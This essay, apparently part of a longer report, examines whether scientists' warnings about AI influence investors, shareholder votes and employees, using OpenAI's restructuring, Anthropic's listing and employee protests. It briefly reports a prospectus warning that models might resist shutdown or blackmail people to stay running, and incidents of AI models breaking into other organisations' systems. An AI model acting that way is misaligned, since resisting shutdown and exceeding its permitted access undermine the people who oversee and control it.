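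Tran and colleagues use Pielke's categories to classify civil society groups as "honest brokers", because these groups cited many kinds of source, and businesses as "issue advocates". The data do not really support those labels, because a campaign group can cite a court ruling, a government report and ten papers that all favour the same policy. The researchers counted sources without examining how commenters used them, and they acknowledge that they did not record which options a comment endorsed.

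They also could not tell whether any of this evidence changed a rule, because many of the consultations have not yet led to one. Earlier research gives universities little reason to expect much influence. In a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues have found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. If that holds for AI, the companies have more influence with their four sources than the universities have with their ten.

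## Do investors react when scientists criticise an AI company?

Investors can refuse a company money or sell its shares on the day a scientist speaks, without waiting for an agency or a legislature. OpenAI's investors used that power to push for the restructuring, and its funding rounds show no sign that Hinton's objections put them off. At a listed company, a single critic would usually have to move the share price by about 3% in a day for the effect to be distinguishable from ordinary noise. In 2007, a cardiologist with new figures on a diabetes drug had an effect that large. A general warning about AI gives investors much less to act on, unless they expect it to lead to a law or a lawsuit.

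### SoftBank's condition

OpenAI told California in May 2025 that its structure had put off investors. It had a reason to exaggerate, because it was defending its restructuring to an official who could challenge it in court. But at least one investor had made a large investment conditional on a new structure.

On 31 March 2025 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion of which it planned to pass on to other investors, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). NBC DFW reported that SoftBank could cut its own investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by 31 December. OpenAI therefore stood to lose $10 billion if the attorneys general did what Hinton and his co-signers asked less than three weeks after the deal.

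SoftBank and the scientists disagreed less than this suggests, because SoftBank wanted a company with ordinary shares and the scientists cared mostly about who would control it. After OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, told reporters that "nothing has really changed" and that he did not think it was the wrong direction. He still expected OpenAI to finish restructuring by the end of the year, though he warned that some people might intervene.

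Goto's remark is the clearest public reaction from a major investor to the concession the critics won in May. It suggests that the concession did SoftBank little harm, though Goto was also reassuring SoftBank's own shareholders about a very large commitment, so he was unlikely to complain in public. But NBC DFW cited a Financial Times report that Microsoft was the main holdout and was renegotiating its contract with OpenAI at the time.

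SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion it had promised OpenAI on 26 December 2025, five days before the deadline. Other investors contributed $11 billion rather than the planned $10 billion because demand exceeded the amount on offer, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank then owned about 11% of the company. In February 2026 it promised another $30 billion, and on 1 April it paid the first $10 billion and borrowed the same amount, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank invested even though OpenAI's directors by then had to ignore shareholders' interests when deciding safety questions.

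### OpenAI's valuations

OpenAI's value rose roughly eightfold in two years. The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026), and OpenAI (2026) announced the March 2026 round. For November 2026, Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the valuation and the first payment. The total raised had reached $15 billion about a week later, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

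| Round | Money raised | Valuation | Approximate gain for existing investors since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | – |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 66% |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 143% |
| November 2026 | $15 billion by mid-month | $1.25 trillion | 47% |

The last column leaves out the new money, because raising $122 billion makes a company worth more just by adding cash. The first three valuations include the money raised in each round but, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026), the fourth does not. The column also doesn't adjust for any new shares that OpenAI issued to its staff between rounds.

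These figures cannot show how investors reacted to the April letter. OpenAI closed the March 2025 round 17 days before the critics sent the letter, and the next round in the table came five months after OpenAI completed its restructuring. No funding round took place in the 18 days between the letter and OpenAI's decision to keep nonprofit control, when investors' fears about the campaign would have been easiest to see.

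OpenAI's valuation could also have risen despite a large loss from criticism. If the scientists lowered the valuation by 5%, OpenAI would have been worth about $897 billion in March 2026 without their criticism, instead of $852 billion. The table would show enormous growth even with that $45 billion loss. Interfax-Ukraine reported that OpenAI's revenue rose by about half in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Growth that fast would hide almost any effect critics could plausibly have.

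The valuation in a private funding round also doesn't reflect the doubts of investors who decline. In a stock market, people who think a share is overpriced can sell it or bet against it, which pushes the price down. A fund that decided not to invest in OpenAI after reading the April letter would not have affected the valuation, provided enough other funds were willing to pay it. So OpenAI could truthfully complain that many investors had declined while SoftBank reported more demand than it could meet. The investors OpenAI described had also declined because they would not accept the old structure, which the critics were trying to preserve.

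Cautious investors may ask for better terms rather than a lower price. Amazon promised $50 billion in the March 2026 round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). An investor worried about broken promises could similarly have demanded a safety condition. Neither Amazon's condition nor SoftBank's required anything the scientists had asked for.

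Investors pushed back on OpenAI's price in November 2026. The company had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but settled for a target of $15–20 billion at a valuation 11% lower. Fears about safety may have contributed, since this came after the Hugging Face break-in and many warnings about extinction in September. But Nairametrics attributes the cut to doubts about spending on AI infrastructure, and Journal du Net describes a cooler market for AI companies in general. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was also $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, so investors could have hesitated for financial reasons alone, whatever they thought of Hinton's warnings.

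### How an event study works

Listed shares have a price every trading day, so researchers can calculate the abnormal return on the day a scientist speaks:

abnormal return = R − (α + βRₘ)

Here R is the share's return on the day and Rₘ is the market's. The number β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's average return on days when the market does not move. Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier period, often several months long.

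If α is 0.02%, β is 1.2 and the market falls by 1% on the day of a critic's interview, the share should fall by 1.18%. If it falls by 3% instead, the abnormal return is −1.82%.

An abnormal return of 1.82% may look like the critic's doing, but shares also move for reasons unrelated to the market or the critic. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, chance alone will produce a move at least that large, up or down, on over a fifth of trading days. To be significant at the 5% level, an abnormal return has to exceed 1.96 × 1.5%, or about 2.9%, which is almost $90 billion for a company worth $3 trillion. An event study would therefore probably not detect a one-day loss of $50 billion at such a company, even if a scientist's criticism had caused it.

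Even an effect of exactly 2.9% would go undetected about half the time, because other news that day might push the price back up. The effect would have to be about 4.2% for a researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Widening the window to three days can capture investors who react late, but it also raises the 2.9% threshold to about 5.1%, because the noise grows with the square root of the number of days.

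Researchers usually address this by averaging many events. With 25 independent events, the noise shrinks by a factor of five, so an average abnormal return of about 0.6% is enough. Independence is hard to achieve here because famous scientists tend to speak at the same moments, such as when a new model comes out or a colleague resigns, and the same few companies are involved each time. If the abnormal returns had a correlation of just 0.1, the threshold for 25 events would be about 1.1%.

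### Three dates in 2023

Hinton's departure from Google became public on Monday 1 May 2023, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, moved by less than 1% that day. An event study of that day alone could not rule out that his departure had lowered Alphabet's market value by 1% or 2%. On the same day, American regulators seized First Republic Bank and sold most of it to JPMorgan Chase, and investors were waiting for the Federal Reserve's interest rate decision. Hinton was also past the usual retirement age, so investors may have learned little about Google's prospects from his departure.

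The 2023 pause letter poses a different problem, because it is unclear which day to study. The letter is dated 22 March, but much of the press covered it a week later. It is also unclear which way prices should have moved. A six-month halt on the largest models would have hurt Microsoft, which was ahead through its partnership with OpenAI, and might have helped Google catch up. A researcher who averaged the two companies' abnormal returns could find no effect even if investors had taken the letter seriously.

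On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board, which included its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, removed Altman. This is the closest the industry has come to a scientist dismissing a chief executive. Microsoft's shares fell by 1.7% that day, although the market closed only about half an hour after the announcement. They rose by about 2% the next Monday, after Microsoft said it would hire Altman. Both changes are small enough to have occurred by chance.

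Microsoft's share price is a poor measure of what investors think of OpenAI. After the restructuring, Microsoft owned about 27% of the company. If criticism had cut OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion by 10%, Microsoft's stake would have lost $13.5 billion, or about a third of 1% of Microsoft's own value at the time. SoftBank is a better candidate because OpenAI makes up much more of what it owns, though its share price also depends on the value of the chip designer Arm, which it controls.

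### Do share prices reflect the risks of AI?

In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) averaged market reactions over many dates, but they studied releases of new AI models rather than warnings. They examined US government bond yields around major releases by five laboratories in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later.

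The fall in yields is surprising. People have less reason to save if they think the world may end or expect AI to make everyone rich, so in both cases lenders should demand higher interest. The fall therefore suggests that the typical release made investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome less likely. In a simplified version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, it would correspond to a drop of about 0.13 percentage points in the yearly chance of either catastrophe or limitless abundance.

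Long-term yields should rise if investors believed Hinton's warnings, but they would also rise if investors believed OpenAI's most optimistic claims, and bond prices alone are not enough to tell which belief is responsible. The evidence about releases is also less solid than the size of the fall suggests. Several releases came within days of each other (three of them in December 2024), so they are hardly independent events, and the statistical significance depends on assuming that the release dates are as good as random.

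*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) comes closer to addressing whether investors care about AI's dangers. It tests whether companies that are sensitive to news about AI risk earn different returns from those that are not. Shen started with 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that mentioned both AI and some kind of risk. Such articles rose from 0.31% of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

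Shen used a statistical model to sort these articles into 18 topics and kept the 14 with enough content about AI risk. Shen then compared the words in each topic with the seven categories in a catalogue of AI risks compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Four categories produced a usable daily measure of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Shen estimated how strongly each American share moved with surprises in each measure, then followed the shares' returns over the next month.

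Only the misinformation measure was reliably linked to share returns. An investor who bought the shares most sensitive to it and sold the least sensitive would have earned 0.49–0.57% a month, or about 6–7% a year, after adjusting for other known sources of return. The associated premium was statistically significant in all 30 versions of a further test.

"Misinformation" is a misleading name for what Shen found, because the measure comes from a single topic and only 36% of that topic's weight went to misinformation. The measure peaked mostly when the newspaper covered policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and voluntary commitments by technology companies. Shen interprets such news as making future regulation easier to predict. Some shares do well when regulation becomes more predictable and badly when policy is uncertain, so investors want a higher return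 for holding them. This premium also appears in data from before ChatGPT's release, so the scientists' appeals of 2023 cannot have created it.

The study does not test warnings about safety. AI system safety and failures is one of the catalogue's seven categories, but none of the 14 topics matched it well enough to produce a measure. The Wall Street Journal did print such warnings, such as an article Shen cites headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction", but the method mixed articles like this one into topics about other things.

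Standard theory also gives a reason to expect no premium, or extra return for bearing risk, when scientists criticise a single company, because investors can protect themselves against one company's troubles by owning many others. Hinton's objection to OpenAI could lower the company's value once, when investors learned of it, without changing the returns they expect afterwards. An event study can detect that one-off fall, whereas Shen looked for a lasting difference in returns.

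If Shen is right that policy news drives the premium, scientists can affect share prices by changing what investors expect governments to do. Scientists' record with legislators suggests this effect has been modest so far, though proposals such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would matter a great deal to shareholders if they looked likely to pass.

### Protests and a diabetes drug

In other industries, share prices respond to outside critics. In 2007 Brayden King and the sociologist Sarah Soule published an event study of protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. Prices typically fell by 1% or less, and King and Soule could detect such small falls only because they studied many protests. Prices fell further when the protest concerned workers or consumers and when newspapers covered it heavily.

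King and Soule also found that protests did less damage to companies that the press had already covered extensively, because investors had plenty of other information and learned less from the protesters. This suggests that an open letter is less likely to move the share price of Alphabet or Microsoft, since few companies receive more coverage. Investors have also heard the scientists' warnings before. When Hinton attacked Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg in November 2026, he had been warning about AI in public for three and a half years.

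A scientist with new data can move a share price far more. On 21 May 2007 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an analysis of Avandia, GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug, by the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic. They combined the results of 42 trials and found that patients on the drug had 43% higher odds of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). GlaxoSmithKline's shares fell by about 8% in New York that day, more than five times the daily standard deviation of 1.5% used above.

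Investors could work out what Nissen's finding might cost them. Avandia was one of the company's best-selling drugs, bringing in roughly $3 billion a year. Doctors could switch patients to a competing drug, and injured patients could sue. The American drug regulator issued a safety alert the same day, so Nissen's finding did not cause the whole fall, though the regulator was responding to much the same evidence.

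Many of the trial results were already on GlaxoSmithKline's own website, where the company had agreed to post them after New York's attorney general sued it over a different drug. Nissen combined them. An outsider can therefore move a share price by analysing public material. AI researchers could do the same, but they would need a finding about a product that customers pay for, such as proof that a widely used model leaks confidential data. Hinton's complaint about OpenAI's structure gave investors no new information about how well ChatGPT worked, and at most made legal trouble look more likely.

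The case also shows that a share price is not a reliable guide to whether the science is right. The regulator restricted Avandia in 2010 and lifted most of the restrictions three years later, when a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the extra heart attacks. Investors who sold their shares in 2007 were still right to expect the drug's sales to fall.

### Alphabet's fall in June 2026

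The largest recent share-price fall that commentators have linked to AI scientists followed news of two departures, not criticism. Quartz reported that Alphabet's shares dropped by as much as 7% on Monday 22 June 2026 and were later trading about 5.9% down. The week before, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, had announced that he was going to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting the shapes of proteins, said on Friday 19 June that he was leaving for Anthropic. American markets were closed that day for a public holiday, so Monday was investors' first chance to react to Jumper's news.

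A fall of 5.9% is about four times the daily variation assumed earlier, so it is unlikely to be chance unless the whole market was also falling sharply, but its cause is less certain. The day before, the Wall Street Journal published an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI models were increasingly interchangeable and that customers should depend less on the dominant suppliers. That was alarming for a company that had raised $141 billion in debt and equity since October to build AI infrastructure. Investors had also known about Shazeer's departure for several days.

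The size of the fall is another reason to doubt that the two researchers' departures explain all of it. Alphabet's roughly 12 billion shares each lost about $22, or some $260 billion in total. Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for the deal that brought Shazeer back from his start-up, Character.AI. Investors may have seen the departures, as the analyst Gil Luria did, as a sign that Google was losing its best people in general. Even so, a loss nearly 100 times the price of that deal is hard to explain by the departures alone, and Nadella probably contributed to it.

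If the departures caused even a quarter of the fall, they cost Alphabet far more than any open letter is known to have cost an AI company. Investors had more reason to fear Shazeer and Jumper leaving to work for Google's competitors than Hinton resigning in 2023 to warn the public. Working scientists can therefore influence investors by changing jobs, which retired scientists can't do, but this influence doesn't depend on being right about AI's dangers.

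### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that lists its shares must tell investors about the risks it faces and can be liable for leaving out something important. Scientists' warnings can therefore reach investors in the company's own words. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation.

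Anthropic's founders did not need anyone outside the company to prompt this wording. They had left OpenAI years earlier because they were worried about safety, and Anthropic had begun the listing process by 1 June, before a researcher resigned in early September with a warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) responded to the resignation with a spoof list of risk factors for the company's lawyers. A draft of the real prospectus leaked later that month, and Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* reported that 80 of its 261 pages dealt with risks.

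The page count is also a poor guide to how frank the company was. Long lists of risks are normal in a prospectus, as Jay Ritter of the University of Florida told CBS News, and they protect the company from later lawsuits. The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. That judgement seems fair, since most of the pages concern hackers, customers, computing costs and other matters that a cloud-software company would also list.

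Anthropic's most useful disclosure for investors may be its warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. If so, shareholders would bear losses that other companies pass to an insurer. When Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road spoke to the Los Angeles Times about models that misbehave, he was likewise concerned less with the threat to humanity than with whether the company could keep growing.

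Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company sold 980 million of them at $83 each, above the expected range, and they closed 17% higher on 19 November, while the wider market fell by more than 2%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. An event study cannot show whether the warnings held the price down, because the shares had no trading history from which to estimate α and β. A first-day gain of 17% is also close to the long-run average for American listings. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that some had predicted, but AI shares had slumped by then.

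Extinction is an unusual risk for investors because they cannot avoid it by buying something else. thezvi observed that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. A shareholder who accepts Hinton's 10–20% estimate of that risk may be frightened for their children and still have no financial reason to sell. Investors do have a financial reason to worry about smaller disasters, because a company can survive one and spend the next decade paying for it.

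### Governance as a risk to shareholders

Investors pay more attention to who controls a company than to scientists' criticism of it. PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private companies, scored Anthropic's governance 8.0 before the prospectus came out and said the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because it is a public benefit corporation, and treated this as more important than OpenAI's charity.

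In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential papers for a stock market listing but had not decided when to go ahead, according to Fortune (2026). The EyesOnOpenAI coalition then wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share sales. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two members of the coalition, explained in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that it wanted the SEC to delay the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI disclosed all the risks of its governance.

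Aguilar and Bracy presented the campaigners' victory as a risk to shareholders. The charity would keep its power to choose the directors even if it sold its entire financial stake. Investors would then own a company controlled by an organisation that gains nothing when the share price rises and has a legal duty to put its mission first. They added that a court might order OpenAI to give the charity more equity, because no independent appraiser had confirmed that the exchange was fair. Delaware had hired a financial adviser for its review, but that is not the same as a published appraisal.

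Delays requested by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are a risk to shareholders. Zico Kolter, who had earlier kept the committee's interventions confidential, testified in Musk's trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Each delay may cost OpenAI sales, so an investor could reasonably pay less for the shares, although the campaigners see the requests as a sign that the system is working.

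Disclosure could work against people who want to preserve nonprofit control. If investors learn more about the charity's powers and pay less for shares as a result, OpenAI's leaders will have a stronger reason to weaken those powers before listing. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the charity's right to appoint and remove directors, and the committee's contractual rights, would survive a listing. That confirmation would protect the public more directly than a risk factor in a prospectus.

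Ten state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, had already written to the SEC in May to ask for especially strict scrutiny of OpenAI's filings, as Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported. They were concerned about what the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* describes as Altman's history of self-dealing. They also argued that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of the shares. Many such funds track an index and have to buy any stock that joins it.

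Neither Aguilar and Bracy's article nor the public accounts of the attorneys general's letter relied on scientists. The critics wrote about conflicts of interest, valuation and legal duties, which are matters for the SEC and to which a computer scientist has little to add. OpenAI has since put off its listing. The Los Angeles Times linked the delay to growing concerns about safety, but those concerns followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems.

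### Shareholder votes

Index funds that cannot sell their shares can still vote on shareholder resolutions. Shareholders in American companies can propose these resolutions, which are usually advisory, and several resolutions have asked for reports on AI. In February 2024 the AFL-CIO, an American trade union federation, proposed that Apple disclose how it used AI and what ethical rules it followed, and won 37.5% of the vote. That December the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, won about 36% for a proposal at Microsoft about where the company obtained data to train its models. Apple's shareholders rejected a similar proposal from the group in February 2025.

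Support from over a third of the votes is high for a proposal that management opposes, and boards often respond to it. But the sponsors were a union federation and a conservative pressure group, and they asked about workers, privacy and copyright more than about catastrophe. The votes at Apple and Microsoft are evidence that large investors want information about AI. Neither those votes nor Amazon's 2019 vote on facial recognition is much evidence that investors were responding to Hinton.

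Shareholder votes in 2026 are hard to compare with earlier ones. In November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that for the coming season they would stop ruling on most requests by companies to leave proposals off the ballot. Companies could then exclude a proposal with less risk of an SEC objection, although the sponsor could still sue. The proposals that reached a vote are therefore a poor sample of those shareholders wanted to put forward, and a change in average support could reflect which proposals companies excluded.

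At some companies, the founders' votes also hide how much support a proposal has among other investors. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about 51% of the votes at Alphabet. If they oppose a proposal and it receives 20% of the total, about 41% of the remaining votes were in favour.

Anthropic's founders have secured a similar majority. A single share held by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and ordinary shares carry the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate trust elects most of the directors. The investors who bought shares in the offering own about 5% of the company, which gives them only a few per cent of the votes. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) slightly exaggerated when it argued that public shareholders would have no voice in the company. But if a scientist persuaded all of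 these investors to back a proposal on safety, the proposal would still need the founders' support to pass.

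## Do employees act on outside criticism?

Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, so employees can put pressure even on a company whose founders outvote every other shareholder. There is little evidence that outside scientists persuade them to do so. In the best-documented disputes, professors either supported employees who had already objected or repeated facts that employees had supplied. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees also used their power to protect their chief executive from his critics.

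### Google and Project Maven

Google supplied software and engineers to Project Maven, an American military programme that used machine learning to label objects in drone footage. The public learned of Google's role in March 2018, after employees had argued about it on an internal mailing list. By mid-May, nearly 4,000 employees had signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against military work (Gizmodo, 2018), and about a dozen had resigned (Fortune, 2018).

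The academics followed the employees, with more than 90 of them releasing an open letter on 14 May, the day the resignations became public, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. In ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, they said they were writing "in solidarity with" the employees who had already objected. By late June the letter had 1,179 signatures, including Bengio's. This outside letter also had a link to the company, because Lilly Irani, who helped write it, had worked at Google.

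Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* recounts that on 1 June, after meeting employees, Google announced it would not seek another Maven contract when the existing one expired in 2019. A week later, Google published principles that ruled out building AI weapons but allowed other military work. The announcement came 18 days after the academics' letter. The gap was coincidentally the same in the OpenAI case, and here the timing is equally weak evidence that the letter influenced the decision.

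In *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing*, Casilli (2018), one of the signatories, described the principles as following "our joint action". But the academics had mostly endorsed what the employees were already demanding. They also wanted Google's executives to call for an international treaty banning autonomous weapons, but the principles contain no such commitment. Google's concessions therefore look like a response to its employees, though the letter may have made the petition harder to dismiss as an internal grievance.

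The employees won partly because Google needed them. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributed AI activists' successes so far to their shared culture and to the bargaining power they had because talent was scarce. The concession also cost Google little, since the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million to the company at first and its 2017 revenue was over $110 billion.

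Google kept its 2026 agreement to let the American military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite opposition from employees. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and that the total later reached about 1,000. Google had already deleted its pledge on weapons in February 2025. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had closed many of the mailing lists they once used to organise. OpenAI, xAI and several other companies had accepted similar terms, so Google could also argue that refusing would put it at a disadvantage.

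Employees still had some influence, however. After OpenAI signed its own military contract earlier that year, staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Nolan reported that Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Because customers were also protesting, it is hard to tell how much of his response was due to the staff.

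### The revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI's board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, also signed. Altman was back by 22 November.

The employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI paid them partly in equity, which they could sell only when the company arranged a sale. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation in a sale earlier that year. Altman's removal put the purchase at risk, and it went ahead after he returned.

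It is unclear how many people signed for the money, because there were other possible reasons to sign. The board had barely explained its decision, and many employees admired Altman. Microsoft was willing to hire them, so they could threaten to leave without risking their careers. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him. Once most employees had signed, anyone who had not would also have stood out.

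A few people known for caring about safety seem to have held out anyway. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, though Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by the following May, and the company had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak.

Employees who joined the revolt could have agreed with scientists' warnings and still preferred Altman to the board. The board had not said that it removed him over safety, and six months earlier he had signed the same statement about extinction as Hinton. The episode shows that most employees sided with management when their shares and company were at stake, which limits what an outside critic can expect from them.

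### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that employees were among the few people able to hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They said ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated.

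The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, and not to punish critics by taking away money they had already earned. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and a culture in which staff could criticise the company openly. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

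Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter. Six of its 13 signatories, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, were anonymous and so could not put their own reputations behind its claims, but the three scientists could. This is the clearest case of prominent scientists giving insiders something they lacked, although the complaint came from the insiders.

OpenAI had already made its most concrete concession by then. When Kokotajlo left in April, he gave up equity so he could criticise the company, Transformer reported. On 17 May the news site Vox revealed that departing employees could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to disparage OpenAI. Altman apologised the next day. The table shows what changed before and after the scientists endorsed the letter.

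| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | OpenAI announces an anonymous hotline for staff |
| 23 May 2024 | OpenAI tells former employees that it will not cancel their equity, and releases most of them from the promise not to criticise it |
| **4 June 2024** | **Right-to-warn letter** |
| October 2024 | OpenAI publishes its policy on how staff can raise concerns |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and makes the largest developers provide an anonymous internal channel |

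The endorsement came 12 days after the May changes, so it cannot have caused them. One employee's refusal to sign and a reporter who had documents are much more likely causes. The letter may have contributed to the later changes, but so may whistleblowers' complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission that summer, alleging that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

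SB 53 gives employees only part of what the signatories wanted. It protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can investigate, but it doesn't protect those who go to a journalist or an independent safety group.

### What former employees knew

The 2025 campaign against OpenAI's restructuring had the same division of labour. A law professor could explain what the charity's articles of incorporation required, but only people who had worked at OpenAI could describe what managers had told recruits about the charter, or how seriously staff had taken nonprofit control. Former employees described both in their court brief.

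Insiders also supplied many of the facts in the April letter. Its complaint about the computing power promised to a safety team drew on what people from that team had revealed. Leike, who co-led the team, said on leaving in May 2024 that it had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The complaint about exit agreements also came from employees. Hinton had never worked at OpenAI, so he had no independent way to check either claim.

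The April letter still had gaps because the former employees no longer attended meetings, and many had left before OpenAI announced its plan. They could tell the attorneys general how the old structure was supposed to work, but had to ask those officials to find out what would replace it.

### A petition that the bosses signed

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,171 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of AI research done by AI. They asked for this because the leading companies thought they were close to automating such research, which could then accelerate until no one could control the results.

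This request is weaker than the one in the 2023 pause letter, because the employees wanted the means to slow down rather than an immediate halt. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory also signed it, so it was hardly a revolt against management. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea.

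The scientists' earlier warnings may have made employees more willing to sign, but the employees knew more than Hinton about how close their companies were to automating research. The break-in was also fresh in their minds. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* notes that Anthropic had suggested in June, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, that the world should have the option to slow or pause dangerous work. The companies and their staff were already moving in this direction.

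John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at a rival laboratory, gave a different reason for signing. He thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A list of 1,171 names can do this better than a letter from professors, because the people on it would have to carry out any slowdown.

Even so, most employees did not sign. By early October nearly 1,400 had, which Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed was 8–10% of the staff at the leading laboratories. About 95% of OpenAI's employees had signed the letter to bring Altman back. The two figures cover different groups of people, but it is striking that a request backed by several bosses, with no obvious downside for those who signed, drew so much less support.

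### Resignations over safety in 2026

Two researchers resigned in February. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that people had told the chatbot their medical fears and relationship problems, and that advertising would give the company a reason to manipulate them. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say exactly why he was leaving, so there is little basis for counting his resignation as a protest against any particular decision.

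Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September attracted far more attention. He had trained models for three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed someone less careful would win if they stopped. He called this a "hubristic gamble" in remarks reported in The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*.

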